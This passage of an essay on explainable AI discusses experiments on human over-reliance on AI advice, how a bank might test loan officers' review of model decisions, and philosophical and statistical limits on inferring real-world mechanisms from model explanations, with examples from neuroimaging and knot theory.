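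### Making readers think first

Another approach is to change when people see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. An AI that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time gave them advice with an explanation. Participants saw the advice and explanation at once in the ordinary designs, while in three others they had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. The table gives average results for 199 participants, who each used two of the designs.

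| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Designs that prompt thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The designs that prompted thought reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still chose correctly far less often than people who had never seen its advice. Their overall accuracy did not improve either. Because a quarter of the advice was wrong, the averages imply that their accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on questions where the advice was right. On a stricter measure, which also counted the replacement ingredient, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

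A bank might accept this trade-off if wrongful refusals are worse than other errors. The experiment doesn't show that making officers decide first is the best of the three designs, because it found no significant differences among them. The apartment experiments provide some separate support for deciding first. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see its weights then did as well as the other participants at correcting its mistakes. But this support comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways.

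Participants found the thought-prompting designs more complex. Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who enjoy mental effort benefited more than those who don't, but only on the stricter measure. Both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient.

### Testing an explanation on its intended readers

A bank that wants to count its officers' review as a safeguard should test whether they catch the model's mistakes. Testing whether officers can predict the model's output from its explanations is easier, but in experiments by Gajos, Glassman and colleagues, results on such substitute tasks did not predict how well people made actual decisions with an AI. Likewise, people were good at predicting the output of the two-feature apartment model but bad at correcting its mistakes.

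A test of how explanations affect readers must include wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a study that used only cases where the advice was correct. Readers could therefore have improved their accuracy by agreeing with all the advice, and the paper acknowledges that wrong advice might have different effects.

A lender can't easily tell which advice is wrong, because a creditworthy borrower may default after losing her job and refused applicants leave no repayment record. The bank can instead test officers with planted faults for which the right response is clear. For example, the model might have used a utilisation of 85% when the card statement shows 35%, or a refusal might depend on the applicant's district. Some of the refusals must be sound, or officers could pass the test by overruling everything. The share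 of faulty files should also be realistic, because officers who find a mistake in every second file will become more suspicious than they are at work.

The bank should then divide the officers at random into groups that see:

- the file alone
- the file and the model's decision
- the same, with an explanation that has no content
- the same, with the real explanation

Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones, because any effect the two share cannot come from the real explanation's content. A shuffled explanation is a stricter version of the same control. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers randomly recombined features and contributions and showed the result to doctors without telling them it was shuffled. If officers follow the model as readily with shuffled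 reasons as with real ones, they are not using the reasons.

The trial should use the officers who will do the job, with their normal number of files and normal incentives. The bank should count separately how often officers follow the model's mistakes and how often they overrule its correct decisions, and set acceptable rates for both in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 64% to 48%, the bank needs about 150 decisions on faulty files in each group. If a fifth of the files are faulty, each group needs about 750 files, and more if each officer decides many of them, since one person's decisions tend to be alike.

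Applicants also read explanations, and use them to decide whether to contest a refusal. The bank could send volunteers refusal letters for invented applications, with some refusals based on a wrong entry in the credit record, and compare how often they dispute the faulty refusals and the sound ones. If a letter reduces both kinds of dispute equally, it has discouraged people from disputing refusals without helping them recognise the faulty ones.

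If the officers sign most of the faulty refusals even with the real explanation, the bank can try a different display, such as a link from each reason to its source document, and test again. Until a display passes, the bank needs another way to catch those faults, such as a program that compares every figure in the model's input with the applicant's documents before an officer sees the file.

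## From explaining a model to understanding the world

An applicant who is refused a loan asks about the bank's model because it decided her case. Scientists who explain a model usually want to learn about the thing it predicts, and a bank's economists might too. If an explanation showed that the lending model relied heavily on how often people change address, the economists might conclude that moving house makes people default.

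### The inference from model to world

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine this kind of reasoning, which scientists use in fields from neuroscience to economics. It has the following form:

1. The model's predictions match what happens in the world.
2. The explanation correctly describes what the model computes.
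3. Therefore the explanation describes how the world produces those outcomes.

Researchers have put much work into making models more reliable and explanations more faithful. Oh and Jin argue that even if both were perfect, explaining the model would not establish how the world works. Scientists check reliability by comparing the model's answers with what happens in the world, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check tests whether the model works in the same way as the phenomenon.

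Testing a network on images from elsewhere can catch some mismatches. The networks that used side markers to recognise COVID-19 on X-rays did much worse on such images. But such tests would miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Suppose that staff everywhere positioned sick patients differently from healthy ones. A single X-ray of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position would then show whether a network relied on the position or on the lungs. To create such an image, or to know which hospital might have one, researchers would need knowledge about the disease or the hospitals that they cannot get from the network. A faithful explanation would also show whether the network used the position or the lungs, but not which of them is a sign of disease.

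Oh and Jin then suppose that a model agrees with the phenomenon on every input and uses no spurious features. It may still reach its answers by a different process. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, describes two programs that calculate factorials, such as 7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. One keeps a running product as it counts, while the other postpones the multiplication until it has counted down to 1. Both return 5,040. If a sealed calculator also gives the right factorial every time, we can't learn which method it uses from even a perfect description of one program. Similarly, if a scientist trusts an explanation of her model and the model happens to share the phenomenon's structure, her belief is true only by luck, because she would have had the same evidence if the structures had differed.

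This argument is convincing for claims about mechanisms, but scientists don't always need a mechanism. Suppose a model agreed with reality on every input, including inputs that experimenters had deliberately changed. If a faithful explanation showed that the model's predicted blood pressure falls as the dose rises, patients' blood pressure would fall too. Oh and Jin count such counterfactual facts as part of a phenomenon's structure, so their conclusion seems too strong for this imaginary case. The exception makes little difference in practice, because researchers have to intervene to find out whether a model predicts the results of interventions.

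A developer could try to avoid the problem by building known causes into the model, so that it can represent only the right kinds of mechanisms. Oh and Jin reply that the explanation would then be right about the world because of the developer's assumptions, not because of reliability or faithfulness.

In *Position*, McCormick (2026) similarly concludes that accurate predictions and a coherent explanation are not enough to show that a model has discovered the right mechanism from data with very many indirect measurements. Many incompatible mechanisms can produce essentially the same relationships in such data. He is particularly concerned with language models, which scientists increasingly use to propose mechanisms.

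### A measurement that only removes noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example in which the model is perfect and anyone can read it, yet the obvious conclusion about the world is false. They were warning neuroscientists against treating a classifier's weights as a map of the brain, a mistake that could lead a surgeon to cut in the wrong place.

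In a version of their example, a sensor on the scalp picks up the heartbeat and a brain signal, which is 1 when a person imagines moving a hand and 0 otherwise. A sensor on the chest picks up only the heartbeat. The table shows four equally common combinations.

| Brain signal | Heartbeat | Scalp reading | Chest reading | Scalp − chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
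| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

A scalp reading of 6 is ambiguous, because it occurs with both values of the signal. The chest reading is useless on its own, since it averages 5.5 whether the signal is 0 or 1. Together, the two readings give the signal exactly:

scalp − chest = (signal + heartbeat) − heartbeat = signal

The best model therefore gives the scalp reading a weight of 1 and the chest reading a weight of −1. The chest sensor doesn't detect the brain signal, but someone who took the size of a weight as a sign of brain activity would conclude that it detects the signal as strongly as the scalp sensor does.

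Post hoc explanations can lead to the same mistake. If the first row is the reference, the Shapley values for the last row are 7 − 5 = 2 for the scalp and −(6 − 5) = −1 for the chest. A faithfulness test would support these values. If an auditor replaces every chest reading with the average of 5.5, the two middle rows both score 0.5 even though their signals differ, so the model needs the chest sensor.

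The model uses the chest reading, but its output does not depend on the heartbeat. If the heart beats harder, both readings rise and the difference between them stays the same. The output changes only if someone edits one reading but not the other, which would represent a heartbeat that reached the chest but not the scalp. Although the model predicts perfectly what the person is imagining, tampering with either sensor would not change what she imagines.

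In the paper's next, more extreme example, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the experimental condition and the other has almost none (0.04). The best combination of the two raises the correlation to 0.92, and it gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

For linear models, the paper proposes a correction that relates each measurement separately to the model's output. One way is to calculate the covariance of the two, which is the average product of their deviations from their means. In the table, the covariance with the output is 0.25 for the scalp reading and 0 for the chest reading, as it should be. Brain researchers use this correction. For example, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to models that predict behaviour from connections between brain regions.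 The corrected numbers show which measurements vary with the prediction, but not what causes what.

Rudin's advice to replace black boxes with inherently interpretable models would not prevent the mistake, since the model in the example is just a subtraction. It is less clear how often the problem matters. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various explanation methods gave importance to noise-only features in artificial data designed to contain them. The paper says the effect on real explanations is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

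### Possible explanations and exploration

Sullivan is more optimistic about learning from opaque models. She distinguishes a how-possibly explanation, which identifies something that could cause a phenomenon, from a how-actually explanation, which identifies what does cause it. Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods gave a how-possibly explanation. Two types of coin on a checkerboard represent people of two races. A coin moves only if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type, yet the board ends up segregated. Schelling had shown that mild preferences could segregate a city. Many years later, empirical studies provided limited evidence that such preferences are an actual cause of segregation.

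Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target "link uncertainty". In her view, this is what mainly prevents scientists from understanding phenomena through neural networks, and opacity matters much less. She supports this by comparing three networks that are about equally opaque:

- A network that recognises melanoma from photographs can add to doctors' understanding, because they already have extensive evidence connecting the look of a mole with cancer.
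- Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from medical records, has weaker support. It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
- A third network guessed from dating-site photographs whether people were gay. Shown one gay and one straight person, with five pictures of each, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth.

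Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that Sullivan overstates how much these models explain. Jensen thinks their data connect them well to the world, but that scientists don't know the causal mechanism behind the patterns. She compares them to phenomenological models, which describe regularities without explaining them. This seems the better description of Deep Patient. Schelling's model contains a possible cause of segregation, whereas Deep Patient shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records, which doesn't yet provide a possible explanation of it.

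A model that explains nothing itself may still help researchers decide what to investigate. *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Zednik and Boelsen, 2020) argues that explanation methods can help scientists work out what a model represents, draw causal inferences about complicated systems, and generate hypotheses about the procedures a system follows. The claim about causal inference needs the most care because, as in the sensor example, a faithful explanation of a perfect model can highlight something that is neither a cause nor an effect of the signal.

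Oh and Jin also accept explanations as a source of hypotheses, if the hypothesis fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems, or can be tested. The last condition is easy to meet, so their argument hardly limits the use of explanations for exploration. The economists could treat frequent moves as a possible cause of default and look for a way to test this, such as by following tenants who had to move because their building closed.

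### A theorem about knots

Mathematicians have used an explained model to find a hypothesis and then proved a version of it. Davies and colleagues (2021) looked for a connection between two kinds of knot invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however someone bends the knot without cutting it. One kind, which includes the signature, comes from algebra. The other comes from the geometry of the space around the knot, if that geometry is of a type called hyperbolic.

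*Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021) reviews work in which mathematicians collected 2.7 million knots and trained a neural network to predict the signature from 12 geometric invariants. They then used the gradient to measure how much each input affected the prediction, and three inputs stood out. They combined these three into a single number, the slope, plotted it against the signature, and found that the signature was roughly half the slope. The slope alone predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, the same as with all 12 invariants together.

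They conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature was limited by the knot's volume, another geometric invariant. This was false. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that they found counterexamples with the help of a different dataset. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021) contains the theorem that they eventually proved. For some constant c, every hyperbolic knot K satisfies

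|2 × signature(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × volume(K) / r(K)³

where r is the injectivity radius, which is small if the space around the knot is very narrow somewhere. Dividing by the cube of a small number gives a large limit, so for such knots the slope may be far from twice the signature.

The proof covers every hyperbolic knot, while the network was trained on only a finite sample. Working toward a proof also led the mathematicians to correct their earlier conjecture, which was based on volume alone and had seemed to fit the data. Because the proof doesn't rely on the network, the theorem would still be true if the network had been unreliable or the attributions unfaithful, so Oh and Jin's objection doesn't apply to it. The explanation helped the mathematicians decide where to look, but they needed a proof before they could claim a result.

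The explanation's contribution is easy to exaggerate. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) credits a saliency map with identifying all four quantities in the theorem, but one of them, the signature, was what the network had to predict. According to the review, machine learning only singled out the three inputs; the mathematicians did the rest. Knots are also an unusually favourable subject, because a computer can generate new examples at will and calculate their invariants, and a proof can settle the question. Testing a hypothesis about a disease, by contrast, may require a clinical trial.

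### Stating the question formally

A mathematician may use an attribution method to learn which invariants to study, and a regulator may use the same method to learn whether a lender uses ethnicity. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that the developers of such methods often don't specify which question the methods answer. The inventors of LIME, for instance, described a procedure but did not say which features it ought to highlight. Whatever LIME highlights then counts as important by definition, so nobody can show that LIME is wrong.

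They want researchers to first find out what users need to know and turn that into a formal problem. Researchers would design a method only after that, then analyse it mathematically and test it on artificial data with known answers. Improvements such as greater stability would come last.

As an example of a formal requirement, they give the statistical association property. A method has this property if

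feature j receives importance ⇒ feature j is statistically associated with the target

The target is what the model predicts, such as the brain signal. Shapley values, LIME and counterfactual explanations all lack the property in general, because they give importance to features like the chest reading. Such features also occur in medicine, for example when a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would use age to adjust the blood pressure reading, but a doctor who saw age in the explanation might wrongly conclude that older people were more likely to have the disease.

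A formal definition can also reveal that a question has no answer in the available data. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues on recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better result from a model. Advice on how to do this generally requires complete knowledge of how the features cause one another, which observation alone can't supply. For example, if an applicant takes a better-paid job, her income will rise but her length of employment will go back to zero.

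Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what users wanted, so they recommend that people from several disciplines agree on it. They also accept that artificial data can never cover every realistic situation. Srinivas (2026) shares the general complaint in a position paper, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*. Afroogh and colleagues, including Haufe, go further. They would keep the technical analysis of models but give up the claim that it explains real-world phenomena. The mathematicians could have worked under that restriction, since they used the attributions only as a clue.

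The statistical association property is less widely useful than Haufe and colleagues suggest. They consider it necessary for all the purposes they discuss, including checking whether a model uses a protected attribute. But suppose a recording fault makes a bank's repayment scores five points too low for everyone in ethnic group B, and groups A and B default equally often. A model that takes ethnicity as an input might learn to add the five points back. Ethnicity is not associated with default here, so an explanation method with the property would have to give it no importance. Yet changing only an applicant's recorded ethnicity could reverse the decision, and an auditor looking for disparate treatment would need to know that.
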